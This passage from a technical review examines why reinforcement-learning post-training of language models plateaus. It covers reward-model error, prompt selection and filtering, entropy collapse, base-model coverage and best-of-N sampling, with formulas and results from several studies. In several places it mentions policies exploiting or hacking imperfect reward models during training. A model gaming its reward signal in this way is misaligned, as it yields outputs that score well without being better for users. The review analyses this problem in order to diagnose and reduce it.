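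A second judge can partly check for this problem. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) retrained a preference model over three rounds and evaluated the results with the model that had supplied the labels and with GPT-4 on a different set of prompts. The online version beat the offline baselines. But GPT-4 is not a human judge, and its preferences may overlap with the labeling model's. The Anthropic comparison is stronger evidence that fresh labels help by human standards, though it tested labels collected in rounds rather than updates after every 64.

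With human raters, updating every 64 labels would also be harder to organize, because the policy would have to wait for each batch of judgments or keep training on a slightly outdated reward model.

### What the Zhipu experiments found about labels

Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues as evidence that RLHF gains very little even from much more preference data. But the plateau Hou and colleagues found at Zhipu appeared as they added unlabeled prompts for training the policy, so it does not show that additional labels are useless.

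Hou and colleagues tested the effect of additional labels in a separate experiment. They trained reward models on 11,000 mathematics questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each, labeled correct or incorrect, for a total of 55,000 to 440,000 solutions. They then kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. They evaluated the reward models on MATH-500 with best-of-4 and best-of-64 sampling from a fixed model.

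Adding questions or solutions per question improved accuracy, but adding questions helped more. An eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each gives the same 55,000 labels as all the questions with five solutions each. When the number of labels was equal, as here, the set with more questions consistently did better.

This agrees with the DeepMind finding that even offline training improved as labels were added. But Hou and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain under reinforcement learning. Their labels also recorded whether a solution was correct, not which answer people preferred.

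They also tested their reward models on unfamiliar answers by having them choose among solutions from Llama3-8B-Instruct. In most cases, sampling more solutions still led to better choices, although some results on GPQA and LiveCodeBench got worse. The check covers only part of the problem. Llama had never trained against these reward models, so its answers were not concentrated among those the reward models misjudge. They did not test whether new labels on the policy's own answers would have restarted the gains on MATH and LiveCodeBench.

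## Redundant, easy and unsuitable prompts

Errors in the reward model explain part of the plateau at Zhipu and ByteDance, but the language model may also have had little left to learn from the prompts. Some prompts may have been too easy, and others may have required answers that the reward model could not grade.

### When every answer earns the same reward

Under GRPO, a group of answers with identical rewards produces no update apart from the KL penalty. We can calculate how often this happens with a verifier that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $N$ independent answers, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

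$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

With eight answers per prompt, a prompt that the policy solves half the time is wasted in under 1% of rounds, and one that it solves 95% of the time is wasted in about 66%. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that it solves 5% of the time is also wasted in about 66% of rounds.

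Training can therefore slow down because the policy has improved, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. If the policy's success rate on its prompts rises from 60% to 95%, the share of wasted groups rises from about 2% to 66%. In a batch of 128 such prompts, only about 43 would still contribute to learning.

The easy prompts that do contribute can still have a large effect on the policy. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the normalized advantages for groups of eight answers. If seven answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65, so an easy prompt mostly teaches the policy to avoid a rare mistake. If only one is correct, as on a hard prompt, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, which teaches the policy to repeat a rare success.

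The calculation does not carry over directly to Zhipu's training, where learned reward models gave continuous scores that almost never tie. With rewards normalized within each group, even a prompt that the policy always answers correctly would have produced full-sized updates. Such a prompt is useless with a verifier but could be harmful here, because the policy would learn features that the reward model happens to favor. ByteDance used PPO, whose value model would learn to predict a high reward on easy prompts, so the advantages would be small but not exactly zero.

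### ByteDance's low-scoring tenth

After the initial run failed to improve on the baseline, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance tried to find the useful prompts among the new ones, most of which had received suspiciously high reward scores. Using a method they called Pre-PPO, they ranked the prompts by score, added the lowest 10% to the original million and trained again. They reasoned that low-scoring prompts are harder to learn from and less exposed to reward hacking. They also normalized the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing, because otherwise most of the selected prompts would have come from whichever domain the reward model scored lowest.

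The policy trained on prompts selected by Pre-PPO matched the baseline up to about step 2,000. The baseline then flattened, while that policy kept improving until step 4,000. This is one of the few results in which changing only the prompts delayed the plateau.

On the harder test set, V2.0, the larger model's overall score rose from 34.0 to 35.1. Going by the published scores, it gained 2.8 points in science and mathematics and 2.9 on unfamiliar kinds of task, but lost a little in instruction following and understanding of context. Some of the gains printed in the same table do not match these scores. Starting with training on coding and mathematics added another 0.3 points.

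Shen and colleagues chose the prompts with the smaller model and reused the selection for the larger one to save computation. A prompt that is hard for the smaller model may be easy for the larger one, so difficulty alone may not explain why the selection still helped. The selection may also have removed prompts that were bad for any policy, such as those on which a policy can easily exploit the reward model.

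When they then loosened the filter to keep 20% or 50% of the new prompts, performance got noticeably worse, and they concluded that good prompts are scarce. But loosening the filter also changes the share of original prompts in the pool.

| Share of new prompts kept | New prompts | Share of the pool that is original |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 67% |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 2,500,000 | 29% |
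| 100% (initial run) | 5,000,000 | 17% |

These figures assume five million new prompts and one million originals. If the original prompts were better on average, performance would decline from the top of the table to the bottom even if the reward scores carried no information. The ablations do not include a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would have tested this. Some indirect evidence favors the selection. Adding all of the new prompts gave the same overall score as adding none, so a random tenth would probably have scored about the same, unless some intermediate mixture was unusually good.

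Even if the selection worked, the rejected prompts were not necessarily redundant. Shen and colleagues still saw marginal improvements when they put the rejected mathematics and logic prompts back. They blame creative writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model had no correct answer to compare against and, according to their analysis of how much answers differ, mostly rewarded large and obvious differences. Their full method also improved mathematics and coding substantially while using roughly as many prompts in those areas as the initial run. These results fit better with some prompts doing harm than with most being redundant.

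### Training on a sixth of the problems, or on one

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers tests redundancy more cleanly, because the reward is much harder to exploit. *LIMR* (2025) includes the control that ByteDance's study lacks. It trained a mathematics model, Qwen-Math-7B, separately on a pool of 8,523 problems, on a selected 1,389 of them, and on a random 1,389.

| Training problems | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
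|---|---|
| All 8,523 | 57.0% |
| Selected 1,389 | 58.1% |
| Random 1,389 | 49.4% |

The selected sixth did as well as the whole pool, so most of the pool was redundant for this model. But a random sixth lost 7.6 points, which shows that the problems were not interchangeable. A developer who doesn't know which problems matter may still gain from doubling the pool, because a larger pool is more likely to include them.

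*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that the selection method keeps the problems whose rewards during training follow the model's overall learning pattern, so someone has to run the training and record those rewards first. The review also notes that the method improved the smaller models tested, and a larger model might need a different subset.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) cut the *LIMR* subset further, training a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 28 of the 1,389 problems. The model averaged 40.1 over six benchmarks with 28 chosen problems, 39.2 with 28 random ones, and 40.1 with all 1,389. Careful selection barely mattered, since the gap between chosen and random problems was about the same as the 0.9-point variation in the random results. Random selection did badly in *LIMR*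 but well here, probably because every problem in this pool had already passed *LIMR*'s selection. The remaining problems were not entirely redundant, since a different method that drew on all 1,389 reached 41.2.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same accuracy.

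Of the 37.6-point gain, about 29 points came from teaching the model to format its answers properly, and only 8.6 went beyond format. Across six benchmarks, 7.0 of 18.1 points went beyond format. One problem is clearly enough to teach a format, and the remaining gain supports the study's conclusion that the base model could already reason this way. Training on one problem also provides some variety, because each round samples new attempts at it. The policy kept improving on test problems even after it could solve its training problem nearly every time. By then most groups would have been wasted, but each rare failure would have received a large negative advantage.

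Pang and colleagues compared training on two prompts with training on 1,209. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for up to 500 steps on one problem that it solved about one time in eight and another that it solved about seven times in eight. Each step used eight answers per prompt. Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

| Benchmark | Answers allowed | Before training | Two prompts | 1,209 prompts |
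|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| MATH500 | 1 | 45.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| AMC23 | 64 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| MATH500 | 64 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 93.1 |

Training on two prompts beat training on 1,209 on MATH500 and the AMC23 mathematics competition problems when the policy had 64 tries, but trailed by 5 to 14 points when it had one. A user normally gets one answer, so 1,209 prompts were clearly better for most purposes. The untrained model could already solve about 94% of MATH500 within 64 tries, so training could add little on that measure.

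Results from such tiny sets also seem to be fragile. Pang and colleagues credit much of their gain to a weighted form of GRPO that counts each failure as $-\lambda$ instead of 0. But their own derivation shows that this weight nearly cancels during normalization, because it scales the rewards' distance from the mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, $1+\lambda$. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about

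$$A^+ \approx \frac{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}{(1+\lambda)\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

whatever the weight. Yet on the same two prompts, the weighted version scored 65.6 on MATH500 with one try and ordinary GRPO scored 58.3. Pang and colleagues mention numerical effects through which the weight could still matter. If those are small, a gap of seven points mostly reflects differences between implementations or between runs, and comparisons of a few points between prompt sets mean little. They also took one training problem from AIME 2025, and removed it from the test.

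### A larger pool that kept helping

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained pretrained Qwen2.5 models without supervised fine-tuning, using PPO with a rule-based verifier and no KL penalty. Performance soon plateaued when they used the 7,500 training problems from MATH, but with a curated set of 57,000 problems it kept rising on both the training data and the benchmarks, and they saw no sign of saturation.

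Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that the amount of data matters, but the two sets differ in much more than size. The larger one includes competition and olympiad problems from several public collections, and synthetic reasoning tasks. The team also removed problems that their verifier could not grade well, such as proofs and multiple-choice questions, and problems that a language model solved too often or never. Training on a random 7,500 problems from the curated set might have kept improving the model for much longer than training on the 7,500 from MATH.

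Difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap. Hu and colleagues used 128 prompts per step, so in 1,000 steps their policy would have gone through the MATH problems about 17 times, compared with just over twice for the curated set. As the policy learned to solve the MATH problems, fewer of them would have produced useful differences between answers, while the curated set had more hard problems left. Hu and colleagues later picked out about 13,000 problems that their 32-billion-parameter model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 tries, and trained it on only those for another 100 steps.

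A small prompt set can also look sufficient if training stops before the benefit of a larger one appears. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, reward and answer length began to climb faster around step 680. Pang and colleagues limited their experiments to 500 steps, so they would have missed a change like that. If both of their runs used two prompts per step, as their setup describes, the run with the larger set also used at most 1,000 of its 1,209 prompts.

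*Learning from Less*, a study by Snorkel AI, shows the same problem at a smaller scale. It trained small language models on counting, graph and spatial reasoning problems with checkable answers. Snorkel AI pointed out that with a fixed number of steps, each example in a larger dataset gets fewer updates. In one setting for the counting task, accuracy fell once the dataset grew past 100 prompts, but the validation reward was still climbing when training ended. The policy may have needed more steps to learn from the extra data, so the drop does not show that the extra data did harm.

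The base model seems to matter most for the smallest sets. The one-example result came from a model already trained heavily on mathematics, whereas Hu and colleagues began with general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 58.0% on MATH500 after the full recipe, while the mathematics model of the same size reached 73.6% with one example. The two studies used different evaluation settings, but a gap of 15 points is large. One prompt was enough to bring out skills that the mathematics model had learned in pretraining. At that size, a large curated set could not make up for the lack of those skills in the general-purpose model.

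At seven billion parameters the order changes, with Hu and colleagues' policy reaching 81.4% on MATH500 and Pang and colleagues' mathematics model reaching 76.2% with 1,209 prompts. Hu and colleagues' larger and more varied prompt set may have raised a weaker starting model above a stronger one, although the two studies used different algorithms and amounts of compute.

These experiments are consistent with the idea that a few prompts quickly bring out what the pretrained model can almost do, and that further progress needs problems the policy still fails. *LIMR* is a partial exception, because training on its 1,389 problems matched training on the full pool. But that pool had only 8,523 problems, and both runs may have been drawing out the same existing skills. None of these experiments varied prompt-set size, difficulty and run length separately on one base model, so how much each contributes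 is unknown.

### Prompts that the reward model cannot grade

A prompt can also be hard and new but still useless because the reward is unreliable. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe encountering this problem at Amazon while training a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. RLHF with a learned reward model came last, after the stages whose rewards are harder to exploit. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, and considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts.

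| Source of prompts | Usable examples | Average score gap between preferred and rejected answers | Average length of preferred answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 4.98 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 6.65 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | 4.18 | 79 |

Chang and colleagues chose HH-RLHF over HelpSteer3, using 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behavior. HelpSteer3 had more varied tasks, and the reward model separated its preferred and rejected answers most widely. But during training, the reward model scored the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3's complex instructions inconsistently. Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team also rejected instruction-following and agentic prompts (tasks in which the model uses tools) because the reward model could not reliably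 judge whether an answer met complicated constraints.

The HH-RLHF prompts also needed cleaning, because training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The filter dropped about a third of the examples because their recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. Chang and colleagues used only the prompts for training, so the quality of the answers should not have mattered directly, but the bad answers were presumably a sign that something was wrong with the prompts.

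With the chosen prompts, the policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, as scored by a language-model judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. These gains show that the chosen prompts worked, but Chang and colleagues give no figures for the failed runs, so we can't tell how much worse the alternatives were.

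Amazon's gain from avoiding the most demanding prompts seems to conflict with Pre-PPO, in which ByteDance gained by keeping the prompts with the lowest scores. But for mathematics and logic, ByteDance's reward model could compare an answer with a correct solution, so a low score was fairly good evidence that the policy had something to learn. Amazon's reward model had no such reference. A low score on a complicated request could come from a poor answer or a scoring error, and selecting for low scores would favor both kinds of prompt.

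When Chang and colleagues trained the model on programming problems, they also had to exclude between 11% and 28% of its answers from the update in each round because those answers hit a limit of 64,000 tokens. After they doubled the limit, training reward began rising again, from 0.34 to 0.42. Snorkel AI reported a more extreme case, in which most answers ran out of tokens before giving a result and adding data had little effect.

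### Choosing prompts as the policy improves

The prompt pool can change during training, since a prompt that is too hard at step 100 may be ideal at step 1,000 and too easy at step 3,000. Chang and colleagues filtered their mathematics, science and puzzle problems twice. Before training, they kept only those that a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, had solved at least once, which removes most problems with a wrong reference answer. They then dropped any problem that the current policy never solved or solved more than 80% of the time.

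During training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,024 prompts, four times as many prompts as they needed. They kept a prompt's answers only if the average reward was above 0 and at most 0.8, meaning that between 1 and 12 were correct. A prompt with a 95% success rate would pass this filter in fewer than 1% of rounds. The filter avoids wasted updates but not wasted generation, because the policy must answer a prompt before the filter can be applied.

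Estimates of a prompt's difficulty from a few answers are noisy. For programming, Chang and colleagues removed problems that the policy solved in all four of its trial attempts. This rule has a 41% chance of removing a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time, and a 19% chance of keeping one that it solves 95% of the time. They kept the problems that the policy failed all four times, since it might solve them later.

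Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, expanded the prompt pool while training a 72-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. They first discarded every prompt on which all 16 attempts failed. Once the success rate on the remaining prompts passed a threshold, they brought back some of the discarded prompts that the policy had since learned to solve. They adjusted the set every 20 rounds, and performance rose steadily during training. Bringing prompts back matters because the first filter removes many prompts that the policy can sometimes solve. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

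Some training recipes now routinely screen prompts in this way. To train its shopping models with GRPO, Tencent prepared 30,976 prompts (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026, *WeMM-Ecom*). The team sampled several answers to each candidate prompt, kept the prompts whose answers received varying rewards, and removed those the model had already mastered.

Filtering for hard prompts produces more groups with a single success, which makes errors in the reward more harmful. In a stage that trained the model to search the web, Chang and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation gave every lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.75, however small its lead over the failures. Removing only the division raised the policy's scores on held-out questions at successive checks from a range of 49.7 to 58.7 to a range of 55.8 to 64.8.

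Chang and colleagues say that progress in their reasoning stage depended more on choosing good prompts than on algorithmic details. Over that stage, accuracy on GPQA rose from 68.2% to 73.5%, while scores on two AIME exams fell by nearly three points, which they consider within the noise for tests of 30 questions. They do not report results for the stage without its filters, so their claim is based on experience with the recipe, not a measured difference.

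## Shrinking variety among responses

The policy learns little from even a hard, well-chosen prompt if all the answers it samples are equally good, because PPO and GRPO learn from answers that do better or worse than expected. Training also makes the answers more alike, because each update raises the probability of the better ones. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance named this loss of variety and reward hacking as the two main obstacles to scaling RLHF.

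### Why learning slows when answers are alike

Suppose the policy gives answer A to a prompt with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise, and an accurate reward model scores them $r_A$ and $r_B$. If $p = \sigma(z)$ and training adjusts $z$, the average reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B\big] = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

With a reward gap of 1, this slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99% or 1%. Policies at 99% and 1% have equally little variety, but if A is the better answer, slow learning does no harm at 99% because the policy has almost nothing left to learn from the prompt. At 1%, the policy has a lot to gain but hardly ever samples A.

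Researchers usually measure variety with entropy. For one token, with probabilities $p_i$ for the possible choices, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy $H$ is 1.04. If training changes these probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.11. The exponential $e^H$ gives the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, which falls from 2.8 to 1.1. Reported figures average $H$ over all the tokens in many answers. They are often well below 1 because the preceding words largely determine most tokens in fluent text. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), earlier theoretical work showed that entropy limits the size of the policy's updates, as in the two-answer example.

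Normalizing rewards within each group, as Zhipu did, keeps the updates large but magnifies noise. If 75% of a measured difference between answers reflects a real difference in quality, halving the spread of quality while the random errors stay the same lowers that share to 43%.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of variety. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that an image generator's pictures became visibly more alike during RLHF while its measured entropy hardly changed. Entropy seems more reliable for language models. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy and the variety of answers fell together during training.

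### Fine and coarse differences at ByteDance

Shen and colleagues found that entropy fell throughout RLHF training and was notably higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, coding and logic. They suggest that a policy that learns mainly from large, obvious differences between answers soon loses variety in its responses, and then can't learn from subtle differences.

Shen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the edit distance between them, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. Changing "<" to "<=" in a program is a single edit, while two stories on the same theme may be thousands of edits apart. They then sorted the prompts by the largest edit distance among the five answers and compared how widely the scores spread under each type of reward.

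Verifiers were the most sensitive to small differences between responses, followed by the generative reward model when it was given the correct answers. Without the correct answers, the generative model gave clearly different scores only when the responses differed a lot.

These results don't necessarily mean that the model without correct answers was insensitive. Two nearly identical stories are usually about equally good, so an accurate grader should give them similar scores, whereas one of two nearly identical programs can work while the other fails. The comparison would be more informative if the rewards had graded the same answers. Edit distance also tends to grow with the length of the answers, whatever their quality. Shen and colleagues call it a coarse proxy that takes a lot of computation.

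Researchers in one study tried to teach the policy fine distinctions first by starting training with only coding prompts, gradually adding mathematics, and finally using the full mixture. On the smaller model, coding scores passed the baseline's plateau by step 1,000. On the larger model, they added this ordering to Pre-PPO, their method for selecting low-scoring prompts. On the harder test set, the ordering raised coding by 1.2 points and science and mathematics by 1.1, but lowered the score on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.8. The overall gain was 0.3 points.

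The early coding gains are partly expected, because by step 1,000 this policy had trained on far more programming than the baseline. That would explain faster progress, but not necessarily a score above the level where the baseline stopped improving.

Shen and colleagues also give a reason for the ordering that doesn't involve variety. The rewards for creative tasks stopped improving test results at about step 2,100, so a policy that starts those tasks later may finish training before reward hacking begins. Running the tasks in the opposite order, or sorting prompts by edit distance within a single type of task, could help separate the two explanations. Shen and colleagues did not run the full ordering from fine to coarse differences.

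Shen and colleagues' entropy measurements also give the theory only weak support. Compared with the baseline, their full method had higher entropy on creative tasks and lower entropy on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Coding and mathematics were among the abilities that improved most, so low entropy alone does not indicate a plateau. The researchers interpret the higher entropy as preserved variety and the lower entropy as a sign that the policy had learned finer distinctions. If both results count as evidence for the theory, the entropy curves can't be used to test it.

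### Preserving entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a close link between entropy and performance in 11 models from four families. The experiments used three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the policies had made 76% of their eventual gain. The results fit the formula

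$$R = b - a\,e^{H},$$

where $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches $b - a$, so the formula implies a ceiling. But any two quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later will fit a smooth curve like this, whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to change the entropy and see whether performance changes too.

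Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, controlled entropy while training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 400,000 mathematics questions. They first show why GRPO lowers entropy even though the advantages in each group average zero. Making an already likely answer more likely reduces entropy, and making it less likely usually raises entropy. Answers with positive advantages were consistently more probable under the policy than those with negative ones, so the updates that reduce entropy had the larger effect. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gives other explanations, including biases from clipping and model architecture, and variance that accumulates over long runs.

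The Entrocraft method sets a target range for entropy at each stage of training. If entropy falls below the range, the policy trains only on answers that did no better than expected, which raises entropy again. If entropy rises above the range, it trains only on answers that did at least as well as expected.

The table compares Entrocraft with plain GRPO and two existing methods by average accuracy, in percent, over 32 answers per question. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit, so unlikely tokens in good answers can gain more probability. Clip-Cov limits updates on tokens that have both high probability and a high advantage.

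| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 questions | MATH-500, 400,000 questions | AIME 2025, 100,000 questions | AIME 2025, 400,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Over the last 300,000 questions, plain GRPO gained only 1.4 points on MATH-500 and lost half a point on AIME, while Entrocraft gained about three points on each. Plain GRPO's plateau resembles the one at Zhipu, although the reward here came from checkable answers.

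The best schedule steadily lowered the entropy target from between 0.6 and 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, so even the best policy lost most of its entropy. A fixed target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to a shortage of poor answers to push entropy back up. Too much entropy also did harm. Clip-Cov reached 79.7 on MATH-500 after 300,000 questions, then lost 2.2 points as its entropy rose out of control.

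Entrocraft finished 3.3 points ahead of GRPO on MATH-500, not far above the two-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues use for differences between training runs. Its 6.8-point lead on AIME equals about two of the exam's 30 questions. Entrocraft also changes more than entropy, because the policy sometimes learns only from its weaker answers. Some of the gain may come from this extra training in avoiding mistakes.

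Jin and colleagues found much weaker effects on accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with several versions of GRPO that left it with very different levels of entropy. The accuracy figures are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Entropy | Average accuracy of one answer | At least one of 64 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
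| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO with an entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Entropy steered by reweighting positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

Entropy varied about thirtyfold across the methods in the table, but the accuracy of a single answer varied by only 1.7 points. The method with the lowest entropy had the second-highest accuracy. Preserving entropy helped more when the model had 64 tries, raising the chance of at least one correct answer by about two to five points. Variety seems more useful to someone who can generate and check many answers than to a user who gets one.

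Jin and colleagues found some signs that low entropy can limit progress. On AIME 2024, plain GRPO improved quickly and then levelled off, while the policy with entropy held near its starting level kept improving and finished higher, though by less than one question out of 30. Across all the benchmarks, the relationship between entropy and performance depended on the task. Lower entropy went with better results on the programming test LiveCodeBench (rank correlation −0.89) and worse results on an instruction-following test (+0.63). On most of the mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero.

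Training length may explain part of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov were at most about a point ahead of GRPO on average after 100,000 questions, and the gap widened later. Jin and colleagues used a much smaller set of problems and may have stopped before a difference could appear. Model size may matter too. The *Recipe* page in the documentation of the training library verl reports that methods for preserving entropy beat GRPO by 2.0 points on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

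These results make it hard to choose an entropy level that indicates a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, yet 0.070 is about four times the entropy of some of the best-scoring policies in Jin and colleagues' study.

*Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents, therefore treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising, on the grounds that "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event". After a collapse, it resumes training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, with more pressure to explore. This rule could still miss a plateau like Zhipu's, where the reward kept rising while accuracy was flat.

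Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that entropy can rise or fall while a policy gets worse. They trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, entropy jumped at about step 400 and scores collapsed on all three tests they tracked. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, but accuracy on GSM8K word problems dropped from 86% to about 32%.

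### Answers the starting model rarely gives

Variety can also be missing from the start. If the SFT model almost never writes a good answer to a prompt, training has little to reinforce. Researchers call the probability that the SFT model assigns to good answers its coverage.

Clay and colleagues tested this by training models to produce one exact film quotation. The reward was 1 if the answer contained the quotation and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length.

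| Model | Chance of the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With 16 answers per prompt, for example, a 3.52% chance of success per answer produces at least one success in 44% of groups, while a 0.48% chance does so in only 7%. In the remaining groups, every answer fails, so the reward doesn't show how to improve the policy.

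Partial credit can make up for poor coverage. When Clay and colleagues also rewarded answers that came close to the quotation, the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B rose to nearly 50%. They also trained a Qwen2.5 model on one AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised its success rate to 10.2%, while also giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Developers could not easily repeat this across thousands of prompts, because rewarding the intermediate steps required knowing the problem's solution in advance.

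Even a reward for the final answer alone can sometimes take a policy well beyond its starting model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on an artificial language in which each problem requires reducing a string of symbols by known rules. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems exceeded the length limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts that combined several steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

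Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then plateaued. It produced many new shortcuts, but most were invalid, so a lack of variety did not cause the plateau.

GRPO does better because it also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a prompt succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the normalized advantages of the answers that contain it gives

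$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

If four of eight answers succeed, and the shortcut appears in one success and three failures, the normalized advantages of the answers containing it sum to $4 \times (0.25 - 0.75) = -2$. GRPO therefore discourages the shortcut, while rejection fine-tuning reinforces it by training on the one successful answer. If all eight answers contain the shortcut, the sum is zero, and GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it.

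GRPO reliably produced useful shortcuts only when the pretraining data contained long chains of simplifying steps. Data with about as many simplifying steps, but fewer in a row, worked less well. The shortcuts became more common only after about 5,000 iterations. The same approach worked with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 27 of 40 problems at the easiest level that required shortcuts and 4 of 40 at the hardest, with 16 tries per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 tries.

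Poor coverage probably doesn't explain the plateau at Zhipu, because best-of-N sampling from a fixed model gained considerably more there than policy training did.

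## Recipe choices: sampling, loss function, precision and run length

Comparing the trained policy with best-of-N sampling can help separate problems in the reward model from problems in policy training. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu compared the two on their average results across MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K. Best-of-N accuracy rose substantially with N, while policies trained with N responses per prompt gained considerably less. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance report that their trained policy roughly matched the best of five SFT answers, but this result is harder to weigh because they mention it in a single sentence without scores.

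### How far best-of-N moves the SFT model

A policy would need to change surprisingly little to match best-of-N. Rank all the answers that the SFT model could give to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a random SFT answer scores lower than a given one. For one random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ answers, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence from the SFT model is

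$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

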